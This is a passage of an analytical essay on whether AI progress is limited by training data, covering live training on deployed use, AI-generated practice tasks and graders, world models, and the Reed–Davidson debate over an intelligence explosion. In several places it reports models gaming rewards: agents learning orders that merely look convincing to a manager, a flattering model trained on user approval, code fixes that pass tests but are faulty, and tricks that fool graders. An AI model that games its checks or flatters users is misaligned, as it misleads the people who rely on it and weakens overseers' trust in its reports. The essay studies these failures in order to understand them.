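Patel himself objects that much of that experience would be repetitive. He expects each of the first 1,000 copies working as consultants to learn a great deal, the next 1,000 to learn less, and the millionth to see little of importance that the others have not. He thinks the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies, so that each further improvement requires many times more copies.

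Suppose consulting contains 1,000 lessons (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 600 each come up in one project out of 100, 300 in one out of 1,000, and 100 in one out of 100,000. N copies of a model complete one project each, and if any copy encounters a lesson, they all learn it. The chance that they learn a lesson that comes up in a share q of projects is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Copies | Common lessons learned (of 600) | Occasional (of 300) | Rare (of 100) | Total |
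|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 190 | 1 | 791 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 259 | 2 | 861 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 285 | 3 | 888 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 300 | 10 | 910 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 300 | 63 | 963 |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |

The first thousand copies learn 791 lessons, and the second thousand add only 70. Between 100,000 and a million copies, the company gets one new lesson for about every 24,000 copies it adds.

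Whether those last lessons matter depends on the job. If an employer has to keep a person on hand because the model mishandles one project in 10,000, learning the rare cases could be worth more than all the earlier lessons. Lessons also go out of date when laws, prices or software change, so even experienced copies of the model would have to keep working to stay current.

If the million copies in the illustration were spread evenly over 1,000 occupations with nothing in common, they would learn about 791,000 lessons instead of 1,000. Real occupations overlap, which would reduce the number of separate lessons but also give copies a head start in each new job. He and colleagues found something similar in simulated training, where a model learned much more from a new environment than from further attempts at a task it already had. If live experience behaves the same way, a company gains more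 from reaching many kinds of work than from having the most users in one. This is the best reason to think that progress might depend on the whole economy.

Some lessons would not be worth pooling. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that the model would have to learn how her lab prepares its slides, and then do the same for every other small task the lab has. What it learned would be of little use to other labs. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for single organisations whose coding habits differ from the general pattern. These versions would also use live data, but there would be many models instead of one that learns from everyone.

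### How long a verdict takes

Programming suits live training partly because programmers react quickly. The first three rows of the table are based on Cursor's accounts, and the others are plausible estimates for jobs that have no live training system.

| Work | When the verdict comes | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the next lines of code | Seconds | The programmer may have changed plans |
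| Editing a program on request | Within an hour | An edit that stays may still be faulty |
| A long programming task in the background | Several hours | One verdict covers many separate steps |
| Restocking a warehouse | Days or weeks | A late delivery may be the supplier's fault |
| Reconciling invoices | At the next audit, if at all | An error that nobody finds looks like success |
| Advising a company on strategy | Years | Markets and competitors also affect the result |

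Running more copies does not shorten these delays. If 10,000 agents each order valves on the same day, the company will get 10,000 results, but only after the valves arrive. If deliveries take 12 days and the company releases a new version of its model every five hours, each result will describe a model that is about 58 versions old. One of the methods that Fallah and colleagues tested became unstable when results were 50 versions old, so a company with slow results would probably have to update its model less often.

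It could instead reward something that comes sooner, such as the warehouse manager's approval of the order. That would risk repeating OpenAI's mistake, because an agent can learn to write orders that look convincing to a manager. Jackson and colleagues see one advantage in longer tasks, which is that feedback comes less often but is clearer because the user judges a complete result instead of a single edit.

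### Who pools learning today

At least in programming, training on data pooled across firms already happens. Cursor trains on its customers' interactions unless they turn on Privacy Mode, according to the June 2026 policy text reproduced by ConductAtlas. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the strongest known case, a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit. The training data included trillions of tokens showing how developers worked with code, software tools and AI agents. Cursor intends Grok 4.5 for finance, legal work and other computer tasks as well as programming.

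Grok 4.5's data from live use was about programming. For other fields, the model trained on science and engineering tasks, research papers and other knowledge work, and in simulated environments that groups of AI agents had built. Cursor did not measure how much the data from live use helped outside programming. The model was also trained on that data before its release, so it is not evidence of a continuous loop like Composer's.

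SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) expects the deal to give it access to the world's largest collection of AI chips. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. SpaceX now owns both the feedback from the coding tool and the computing power to train large models on that feedback.

No company has publicly reported the full arrangement Patel describes, in which agents in law, sales and logistics learn on the job and what they learn is combined in one model. The published cases come from programming and chat, where users react within seconds or hours and the company that trains the model also runs the product.

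## Whether AI can make its own training tasks

Live training suits a company with many customers who react quickly. A lab that could generate good practice tasks by itself would not need those customers and could stop paying suppliers hundreds of dollars per task. Its AI systems would have to choose what is worth practising, build an environment, write the instruction, set the difficulty and write a grader that a model cannot easily fool. Researchers automated parts of this process in 2026 and had the most trouble with the grader.

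### Broken websites and cosmetic difficulty

Environments that AI writes often don't work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes websites that a language model generated for training agents. Only 48.6% of the tasks on them were possible to complete, and agents that practised on the raw sites learned little because defects in the sites caused many of their failures. Three rounds of automated repair reduced the defect count from 12.4 to 4.2 and made 90.7% of the tasks possible. Agents learned better on the repaired sites, but the researchers tested them on other generated sites, so the result does not show how they would do on real ones.

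Tasks written by a language model can also look harder than they are. If a developer asks a model once for a hard task, it tends to write one with convoluted wording that models of similar ability can still solve. *AutoGym* (2026) calls this difficulty "largely cosmetic". A developer can learn how hard a task really is only by having a model attempt it several times.

*EnvHarness* (2026) avoids some of these problems by starting from environments that already work. Its software reshapes them around an agent's weaknesses and keeps the original grader. Agents that learned from the reshaped environments scored up to 9.0 points higher on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks than agents that learned from the originals. On a set of real software bugs, they kept improving as the number of environments grew, whereas agents that used ordinary real or generated environments levelled off. The method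 gets more out of human-made environments but still depends on people to build them.

A model can learn from a task it passes about half the time, but that doesn't mean the task is worth learning. *CompassPlay* (2026) addresses this with one model, the proposer, that writes tasks and another, the solver, that attempts them. The training software rewards the proposer when practice on a new task would shift the solver's weights in the direction that would improve the solver on a fixed set of reference problems. In the coding version, the reference problems and their solutions come from outside the system, so people still decide what the solver should get better at. Many such sets exist for programming, but a lab training a model to do an invoice clerk's work would first need a set of solved reconciliations.

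### An agent that explores before it sets a task

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer produces the instruction, the difficulty and the grader together. One of the test environments is AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. For example, the proposer might find a note listing what three friends owe for dinner and send each friend a payment request. The software saves a snapshot of the apps' data after each request and at the end. The proposer then writes the instruction, "Ask everyone for their share of Friday's dinner". The software resets the apps and gives the solver only that instruction. The solver passes if its final changes to the data match the proposer's.

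The task must be possible, because the proposer has just done it. Nobody has to write a test either. The proposer can also set tasks that it might fail if someone else set them, because reaching a result and then describing it is easier than reaching one that someone else has specified.

The proposer earns most of its reward for difficulty, according to the formula

difficulty reward = 1 − |2p − 1|

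where p is the solver's pass rate. A task that the solver passes half the time earns 1, one that it passes 25% or 75% of the time earns 0.5, and one that it always passes or always fails earns nothing. The proposer also earns a little for including intermediate steps and using a variety of actions.

The snapshots also allow partial credit, so the solver can still learn from a group of attempts that all fail. If each of eight failed attempts is equally likely to have completed zero, one or two of the intermediate steps, the chance that all eight completed the same number is 3 × (1/3)⁸, or about 0.05%.

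On AppWorld's human-written tasks, a model with 30 billion parameters that had practised only on generated tasks succeeded 59.67% of the time. The strongest earlier self-play method, in which models practise on tasks set by models, reached 51.93%, and RL on human-written tasks reached 62.65%. Practice on generated tasks therefore closed about 72% of the gap between those two results. AppWorld's human-written tasks reportedly took five months of human effort to produce. With smaller models, the method beat the same earlier one by 18.67 points in a simulated household and 7.23 in a simulated science laboratory. In all three environments, models that practised on generated tasks and then on human-written ones did better than models that practised only on human-written ones.

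This is good evidence that AI can write useful tasks inside an environment people have built. It doesn't show that a model could work in an unfamiliar environment, because Liu and colleagues trained and tested in the same simulated worlds. Their grader also works only when an instruction has one correct result. If two of the friends are a couple, for example, the grader fails a solver that sends a single request for their combined share, even if that would be just as good.

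### Graders that models write

A grader has to recognise every correct solution to a task, while a solver needs to find only one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can write graders for 222 tasks. For each task, the model received the instruction and the environment, and wrote a program that passes or fails any attempt. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included standard solutions, other correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to cheat. A grader's score is the percentage of correct solutions it accepts plus the percentage of incorrect ones it rejects, minus 100. A perfect grader scores 100, and one that gives every attempt the same verdict scores 0.

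GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, among 19 models running in the same software. Its graders rejected 94.6% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code scored slightly higher, at 66.2. The older GPT-5.1 scored 22.2, so models are improving quickly at this. But they did worst when the grader had to inspect what an agent did to the records in an application, which is the kind of check office work usually needs. On those tasks the 19 models' graders accepted an average of 27.7% of the correct solutions, compared with 79.2% when they only had to check which functions an agent had called.

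In one task, an agent at a simulated bank had to handle a customer who wanted to close a credit card. Astra wrote a grader with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless one, looking up the customer's past disputes. The grader rejected all nine correct solutions because each included that lookup. Astra had tested the grader on its own solution, which also omitted the lookup, and ran out of test runs before confirming that any complete solution would pass.

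About nine in ten wrong rejections came from graders that rejected everything. A developer can catch these graders by testing them on one solution known to work. If the same proportion holds for Astra, roughly 29% of its graders reject everything, and the rest accept about 95% of correct solutions and 8% of incorrect ones. The table shows how many of the remaining graders' passes would go to incorrect solutions.

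| How often the model really solves the task | Share of its passes that are undeserved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 2% | 80% |

These figures assume that a model's failures resemble the wrong solutions in the benchmark. Many real failures would be more obvious, which would lower the share, but a model in training repeats any trick that works, which would raise it.

People also write faulty graders. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 because the original graders were wrong. They discarded all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passes.

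### Induction Labs' terminal experiment

A model can practise without a separate grader by predicting what will happen next. When it types a command into a terminal, a text window for running programs, the computer's reply shows whether its prediction was right. A model that learns to predict an environment's responses is called a world model.

*David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, 30 November 2026) reported that Induction Labs had trained a terminal world model on experience the model found for itself. Li's method, which the article calls intrinsic discovery, produced up to five times more diverse states (different situations in the terminal), and that stage of training used no human-supervised data. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test, AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2.

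*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) explains that AgentWorldBench gives a model the history of a session and the latest command, and the model has to predict what the terminal will show next. If the V2 test has the same design, as its name suggests, Induction Labs' model was better at predicting a terminal's replies, which does not show that it was better at getting work done in one. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general model, and AgentWorldBench's standard procedure is simply to prompt a model for the prediction, so a specialised model trained on terminals should have an advantage.

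Sol was a strong opponent but no longer the strongest. It scored 85.77% on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which tests whether models complete tasks in a terminal, and ranked third on 1 October behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored just over 87%. The claim about human data covers only one stage, so the model may have learned a lot from people's writing before it started to explore.

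The greater diversity of states may not matter much either. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can raise its novelty score by producing incoherent output. This is easy in a terminal, where random characters produce an endless variety of error messages.

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 ways of rewarding an agent for exploring without a task. Some rewarded variety, such as visiting unfamiliar states, and others rewarded curiosity, which usually means finding situations that the agent's world model predicts badly. The researchers then used the resulting world model to train the agent for specific tasks that it had not practised in the environment itself. In simulations of simple moving bodies, many of the methods did as well as an agent that had practised the tasks directly. In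 Craftax, a game in which players gather materials and build tools in sequence, the best method reached only 51% of that agent's performance. Methods based on curiosity did best overall. Many of the methods that rewarded variety had beaten random exploration with the moving bodies but gave no benefit in Craftax.

Odyssey, a company that builds world models for uses such as robotics, education and gaming, used the same principle as Induction Labs in an older project. It trained an RL agent to explore games for situations that its world model got wrong, and used those failures as training data (Hawke, 2026, *Introducing PROWL-1*). There is also some evidence that this kind of experience helps with real tasks. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, agents that learned from the consequences of actions they had proposed themselves did better than agents that only imitated experts, and the advantage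 was larger on unfamiliar kinds of task. So Induction Labs' model may well be a good starting point for an agent. The obvious next experiment is to give it RL on terminal tasks and compare it with a model trained without the exploration.

### Work that no checker settles

A terminal always returns the true result of a command within milliseconds, but a customer's reply to a sales plan comes weeks later, and no computer can produce it on demand. Other self-play methods also depend on an outside source of truth, including several described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026). Absolute Zero sets programming problems and runs the code to check the answers, while SPICE takes its questions and answers from documents.

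Agent0, another of these methods, treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question six times and the right answer four times. Under GRPO, each wrong attempt would get a weight of about +0.82 and each right one −1.22, so training would make the wrong answer more likely. This may be rare in arithmetic, where correct answers agree and errors tend to differ. Ten sales plans would either all differ or agree because the model tends to write one kind of plan.

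A generator can always invent a definition of success. For a price negotiation, it could create a supplier who will secretly accept $9.20 per valve and score the agent by how close it gets. The grader would be exact and hard to cheat. But it would measure skill against a supplier who never walks out, resents a hard bargain or raises the price next year, unless the generator included those possibilities with realistic probabilities. Reed makes the stronger claim that market signals cannot be simulated.

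*Memphis* (2026) describes one way to keep an invented world close to a real one. Its developers started from the records of an AI model's real attempt at a job that involved hiring workers, buying from shops and satisfying a client. In the simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol plays all the people and controls the traffic and the passage of time. It can consult the chats with the real workers to see how they behaved. Its instructions forbid it to add a shop, price or skill that is not in the records, to spare the agent a setback because its plan is good, or to add one to punish a bad plan. These rules make the simulation much harder to bend in the agent's favour. However, somebody has to attempt the job in the real world first, and when an agent tries something that nobody tried in that attempt, GPT-6.1 Sol has to guess how people would have reacted.

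Developers can instead use a model as the judge. According to Liu and colleagues, *J-Zero* (2026) uses a learned judge for open-ended tasks. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that generates tasks and checks whether repeated answers agree when an answer can be verified. For other tasks, it uses a preference model, which predicts what people would like. A preference model brings human judgement, including its blind spots, into the training. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o had also learned from users' approval.

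### The human-quality ceiling

A judge that predicts human preferences is of little use for training a model to produce work better than people can recognise. Tom Davidson, in the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, describes a broader version of this limit, the "human-quality ceiling", which is the best data that a lab can easily get from human experts or things they have built.

Davidson argues that labs have so far improved their data by extracting quality that already exists. They filter the web, pay former bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and have models rebuild existing software. Some of what researchers measure as better algorithms may be better data of this kind. Above the ceiling, there is no existing quality left to extract, so AI systems would have to construct demonstrations better than any they had seen, by thinking for a long time about each one, or build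 environments that teach a model to write better software than any that exists. Davidson expects this to be harder, so he expects AI progress to slow when it passes the ceiling.

He argues that the slowdown happens only once because every later generation of AI is slowed by the same proportion. If each generation was going to take less time than the one before, it still will when they all take 50% longer. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, starting from a case where each generation takes half as long as the one before. In the last two columns, better data becomes harder to construct as AI goes further beyond human experts.

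| Step | No ceiling | Every step 50% longer | Handicap grows by half at each step | Handicap doubles at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 24 |
| Third | 3 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 24 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 24 |

Davidson's conclusion holds in the second column and more weakly in the third, but in the fourth progress stops accelerating. His argument therefore depends on the handicap staying constant, which he mostly assumes rather than shows.

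Board games are the clearest case of AI continuing to improve on training tasks it made itself. Programs that played against themselves became far better than any person. The rules decided who won, and a rule for checkmate works equally well at every level of play, so the games did not get harder to grade as the programs improved. Davidson similarly argues that it is easier to construct difficult challenges and verify the answers than to solve them, and that human experts already build RL environments that produce data above the experts' own level.

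The evidence on graders makes this doubtful for other work. In one *VerifierBench* task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a perfect grader after carrying out the customer's exchange itself and recording the result. When it didn't complete the exchange, it wrote a grader that rejected every correct solution. *Explorer-Zero* also gets its graders from a proposer that has already done the task. In these cases, checking was no easier than solving, and a system that must solve a task before it can grade it will have trouble setting tasks well beyond its own ability.

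Thinking for longer did not help much either, although Davidson expects it to be one way to produce better data. When Yin and colleagues raised Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, its graders' score rose by 0.5 points in one software setup and fell by 1.3 in another. But the model had only 20 test runs per task and used them all far more often at high effort, so the limit may have hidden a benefit.

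*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) gives Davidson some support. In the experiment, one system searched the space of all possible computer programs for ones whose output would be useful training data for a model. Neither the system nor the model trained on any natural data, yet the model got a little better at predicting several natural datasets, and the improvement followed a predictable curve as the researchers used more computing. This shows that a system can construct data with some general value without natural data. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, and the model is still very far below the human-quality ceiling.

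Davidson gives a reason to think that the whole effect may be small. In many areas, labs' data is already close to the best that experts can produce, so if software progress there has not slowed, the ceiling cannot matter much. But steady progress is weak evidence that the effect is small, because new techniques could hide it. Davidson himself writes that the shortage of good internet data should have slowed progress in 2025, and that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. He would be surprised if the data problems he identifies made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

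His case is strongest for AI research. A lab can test a new training method by training a small model with it and measuring the result, and the researchers, experiments and records are all in the same company. That makes AI research more like a game with fixed rules than like selling valves, although results from small experiments may not hold in large ones. For most other jobs, he relies on the sample-efficient learner he expects the explosion to produce.

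## 2026: the dispute over whether one lab's research is enough

Davidson's forecast for most jobs depends on AI that can learn a job from no more experience than a person needs, which nobody has built. Reed argued in May 2026 that a lab working in isolation could neither develop such AI nor do much with it. Davidson addressed most of the same points in September and concluded that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it. Both expect AI to eventually overtake people across the economy, but they disagree about whether it has to work throughout the economy first.

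### Reed's argument

Reed attacks the idea that superintelligence, meaning ability beyond the best human experts in nearly every field, would arrive soon after labs automate AI research. His argument has five steps:

1. People and models become good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the material their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Better sample efficiency does not help, because for most tasks no usable data exists at all.
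4. Simulation does not help either. Automated researchers cannot judge success at a task they have never met in reality, and some of the data consists of people's choices, which do not exist until people make them.
5. The data for superintelligence in most fields will therefore come only from using models throughout the economy.

The alternative, in his view, is a "Goodhart singularity", in which an isolated lab's models score far higher on its tests but improve little at anything else. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

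Reed's evidence for the first step is how uneven models' abilities are. Few people in 2016 would have predicted a system that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lost at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize's account of its work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model. If practice on one task easily improved performance on others, he would have expected the labs to have shown it by now. Surge's experiment with its simulated computer shop suggests that practice helps with other tasks a little more than Reed's evidence implies.

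Reed supports the second step with a thought experiment about how far AI coding would have got with today's talent and computing if the internet had never existed. Reed guesses that progress would have been very painful and taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even 20 billion hours is about 230 times the 10,000 years of round-the-clock practice that Mechanize thought might make models broadly competent. The two figures are compatible because Mechanize assumes a model that has already been trained on internet data. Reed claims that for most jobs the internet might as well not exist, because it holds advice about the work but no record of anyone doing it.

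The third step is the weakest as he states it. A company's ledgers, e-mails and chat messages exist, and firms like OOAK already buy them. A lab lacks only permission and a few months to collect them, and a more efficient learner would need fewer records. The step holds better for events that have not happened, such as how customers will respond to a product that no one has sold, because nobody has data on them.

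In the fourth step, Reed first asks how a future Claude 8 could know that its new algorithm had made Claude 9 a better president if all it had was a test of presidential skill. He compares this to the bug fixes that passed automatic tests but that human maintainers would have rejected. He then draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge no central planner could collect. Millions of people reveal what they want by what they buy, and a simulator cannot copy preferences they have not yet revealed.

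Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, but about five minutes into the game the plan no longer predicts anything. The example illustrates the limits of planning better than the limits of learning, since a person who loses the first game usually plays the second one better. Human managers don't know their customers' future choices either, and they run companies anyway. So the Hayekian half is a strong reason to doubt that a system fresh from the lab could run a business far better than any person, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could learn to run one about as well as a person.

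Reed allows some exceptions. Labs are their own customers for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work, so they can practise those in-house. A lab could also build its own factories and put cameras on the workers. He thinks this would still tie the pace of progress to the lab's involvement in the real economy, partly because of the high cost.

### Davidson's reply

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson divides the coming years into three phases and asks which kind of data could run short in each. The table summarizes his answers.

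| Phase | Quantity (more of the same) | Quality (better examples of the same skills) | Coverage (skills the data lacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, until AI matches people at AI research | Already limits the gains from pretraining | Already limits the gains from pretraining | Labs may have to build data for most parts of AI research |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a serious limit | Harder to improve above the best human work | New techniques arrive without a human literature |
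| Broad deployment | An efficient learner needs little | An efficient learner can use messy records | Labs must gather records of most jobs |

He concedes much of Reed's point in the first row. He writes that skills learned through RL still seem to generalize only to a limited extent, so automating AI research might itself require recording researchers' screens or building environments for task after task, which could cause a significant delay. A lab does have an advantage here, because the real workplace is its own office. When a model does a research task badly, the lab can see what went wrong and correct it, which it can't do at a law firm it has no access to.

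Quantity matters little in the second phase because software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data. Researchers can also reuse one dataset in every experiment. Davidson makes an important exception for algorithmic advances that work only at larger scale, with more computing and more data, because computing by definition grows slowly during a software intelligence explosion. Forecasters judge whether progress would accelerate using r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If advances that depend on scale make up half of progress, r drops by half, so a value of 1.5 would become 0.75 and there would be no explosion. Davidson says this could very plausibly happen. He fairly classes it as a shortage of computing rather than data, so his conclusion about data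 does not establish that an explosion will occur.

He dates the start of the explosion to what he calls AI-human parity, when a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers working without modern AI. People and AI together would achieve much more than either alone, perhaps ten times as much. If mental labour accounts for half of software progress and computing for the rest, ten times the labour would speed up software progress by a factor of 10^0.5, or about three. He estimates that AI progress as a whole would go about twice as fast.

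### The paradigm tax

When AI researchers match human ones overall, Davidson expects them to be faster and far more numerous but worse at learning from few examples. They would have caught up by training on human material, including millions of posts explaining today's techniques, billions of lines of code and years' worth of environments. None of that material would cover what they went on to invent.

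Models learned to use the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from a huge number of tutorials, questions, answers and programs that used it in different ways, rather than from the paper that introduced it. If AI researchers replaced it with something better, the next model would have only a handful of AI-written reports to learn from. It might do worse research with the new design than with the old one, and could even become worse than human researchers again. Davidson calls this setback the paradigm tax. A lab can make up for it by having AI write many varied examples, by improving the learning algorithm, or by letting models study for longer within a session. It can also avoid the tax by passing over promising techniques, but that slows progress too.

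Davidson says in one place that every new paradigm carries about the same tax, and in another that the tax disappears once models can learn new concepts without human writing. If four generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a 50% tax on every step adds about 11 months, while the same tax on only the first step adds six. Progress accelerates in both cases, but, as with the human-quality ceiling, it would stop accelerating if the tax grew fast enough from one step to the next. Generating examples also uses computing that the lab needs for experiments.

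A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter version raised a more basic objection, that good research judgement on a moving frontier may itself require learning quickly from few examples, because each new technique comes with few results to learn from. If so, the explosion could not start until AI matched human sample efficiency, so it could not be how AI got there. Davidson expects AI to work around the weakness at first by checking, testing and thinking at great length, while people keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce. He thinks AI will eventually learn new ideas better than people do, because thousands of copies of a model can practise a new technique at once and gain more experience of it than any person could in the same time.

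### From the lab to everyone else's job

Davidson's third phase depends on a distinction between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is hopeless at Go, but AlphaZero, the DeepMind method that learned chess by playing against itself, learned Go the same way. Davidson accepts most of what Reed's first step requires, that the network a lab ends up with would not instantly replace every worker, but he argues that the method would carry over to other work.

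Forethought's essay lists four ways a lab could build an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. The lab could improve training from scratch, though Davidson is least confident in this route because he does not know how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. It could improve how well models learn within a session, perhaps by letting them keep notes in an internal code richer than words. It could use AI to turn a little real data into a lot of practice material, or search for entirely new approaches. Davidson expects some combination to work.

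The lab would then gather records of each job. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. He expects employers who at first refuse to share their data to do so once a rival has adopted AI.

Davidson proposes that a lab develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then test whether it also learns very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a government's IT systems. The lab would keep revising the method until it transferred well, and a few of the tests would be real-world tasks. Reed had already argued in his essay that a lab needs a varied set of real problems to tell whether one learning method is better than another, and that evolution had such a set when it shaped the human brain. They therefore disagree about whether doing well on tests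 like Davidson's predicts doing well at a job.

Suppose a lab tries many learning methods and keeps the one that scores highest on its digital tests. The table shows how much better than average that method would be at learning real jobs, depending on how strongly test scores correlate with that ability. The unit is one standard deviation among the methods tried, and the correlations are invented.

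| Correlation between digital tests and real jobs | Real gain from the best of 100 methods | Real gain from the best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lab would measure a gain of 2.5 or 3.9 in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the apparent progress would be real, and an automated lab that could try 10,000 methods would benefit from doing so. At 0.1, Reed would be right that the lab was mostly fooling itself. The calculation assumes that the relationship stays the same for the best scorers. It often does not, because methods that win by a wide margin may do so by exploiting the tests.

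A lab cannot find out which row it is in from digital tasks alone, but it would not need the whole economy either. If the true correlation were 0.5, a lab could usually detect it by trying about 30 methods on real jobs, though each trial would take as long as it takes to learn the job. Davidson's plan includes a few real tasks for this reason, and labs with many customers already have access to some. Davidson and Reed disagree less on this point than their conclusions suggest. Reed's conclusion holds only if the correlation is close to zero or real trials are very slow, and his only evidence for either is the faulty graders.

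The digital tests have a weakness that adding more of them would not fix. Almost all of them use tasks with quick, clear results, because those are easy to test on, but work on invoices and sales plans often lacks such results. A method could transfer perfectly from coding to World of Warcraft and still learn badly from a vague complaint that a manager makes three weeks after the work is done.

### How far AlphaZero and the Transformer carry

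AlphaZero learned games as different as chess and Go, but only games with an exact grader and a perfect simulator. Ege Erdil of Mechanize made this point in *AGI is still 30 years away*, telling Patel that people had tried the approach on mathematics and other fields without much success. AI has since become extremely good at mathematics, but through language models that first learned from human writing.

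Davidson leaves out a case from the history of Universe. A3C, the method behind OpenAI's starter agent, worked across many Atari games and would have looked like a general learner to anyone who tested it only on them, but it made no progress when rewards were rare. The Transformer is a better example for Davidson, since it began with text and now handles images, sound and the control of robots, which have much less in common than two board games do.

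But the Transformer needed a great deal of data in each of those fields, and AlphaZero played millions of games. They are evidence that one method can learn many things, but not that it can do so from as little experience as a person has, which Davidson's one-year estimate also requires. The human brain is the only learner known to do both. Davidson stresses that evolution shaped it for hunting on the savannah and that it turned out to work for string theory, without anyone testing for transfer. Reed can reply that evolution selected on real problems over a very long time. The human case shows that such a learner is possible, but it gives little evidence about whether a lab could find one in a year using digital tasks.

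### Erdil's economic objection

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubted that AI research would be much easier to automate than other office work, because a researcher's job is also messy and full of detail that tests leave out. He also thought that research effort, computing for experiments and real-world data each limit progress, so multiplying research effort alone would soon stop helping. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong".

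Erdil did expect explosive progress eventually, but from a wider loop. AI would automate much of the economy, and the economy would produce more chips and data for improving AI. Like Reed, he thinks a lab needs the economy for practice material, but he thinks it needs the economy for computing power too.

In the same interview, Patel mentioned a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their computing, they would make about a third of their usual progress. That would make computing a fairly weak limit on progress. Erdil replied that a single researcher with less computing still benefits from everyone else's experiments, and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has less.

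### The record on AI research

Supporters of the lab-first view predicted that AI would get good at AI research early and quickly. The best test of this so far, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures research judgement. It gives models eight new research problems, including choosing pretraining data and training small language models. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model, the same in every run, writes all the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and budget, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

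They measure judgement by how much computing it saves. A model that reaches the expert's score with 20 hours of computing when the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This counts against Erdil's expectation that AI research would resist automation about as much as other office work, where models still lag behind employees.

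In the same experiment, the models' final scores have improved less dramatically than the speed at which they reached the expert's score, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published parts, some changed a part, and none included a part that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention. The test therefore covers techniques people have already written about, where Davidson expects AI to be strongest, and offers no evidence on how models would cope with the paradigm tax.

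Jaffe and Sherburn tested a variation that bears directly on Reed's fourth step. On four of the problems, they hid the scoring method, so the model had to work out for itself whether it was improving. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. If the effect is real, each model lost roughly half of its efficiency or a little more without the grader, a large loss but far from the collapse that a Goodhart singularity would involve. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it judged similar to the hidden one, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Most jobs outside AI research would have no public dataset to use this way.

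Jaffe and Sherburn note that they left out a large part of judgement, choosing a problem worth solving. Other results suggest that models are weaker at this. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic tested how well models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Fable 5 matched their choice 60% of the time, while human researchers did so 77% of the time. The test had 92 pairs of proposals and guessing would score 50%, so the model did only slightly better than chance.

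### The shortened forecasts

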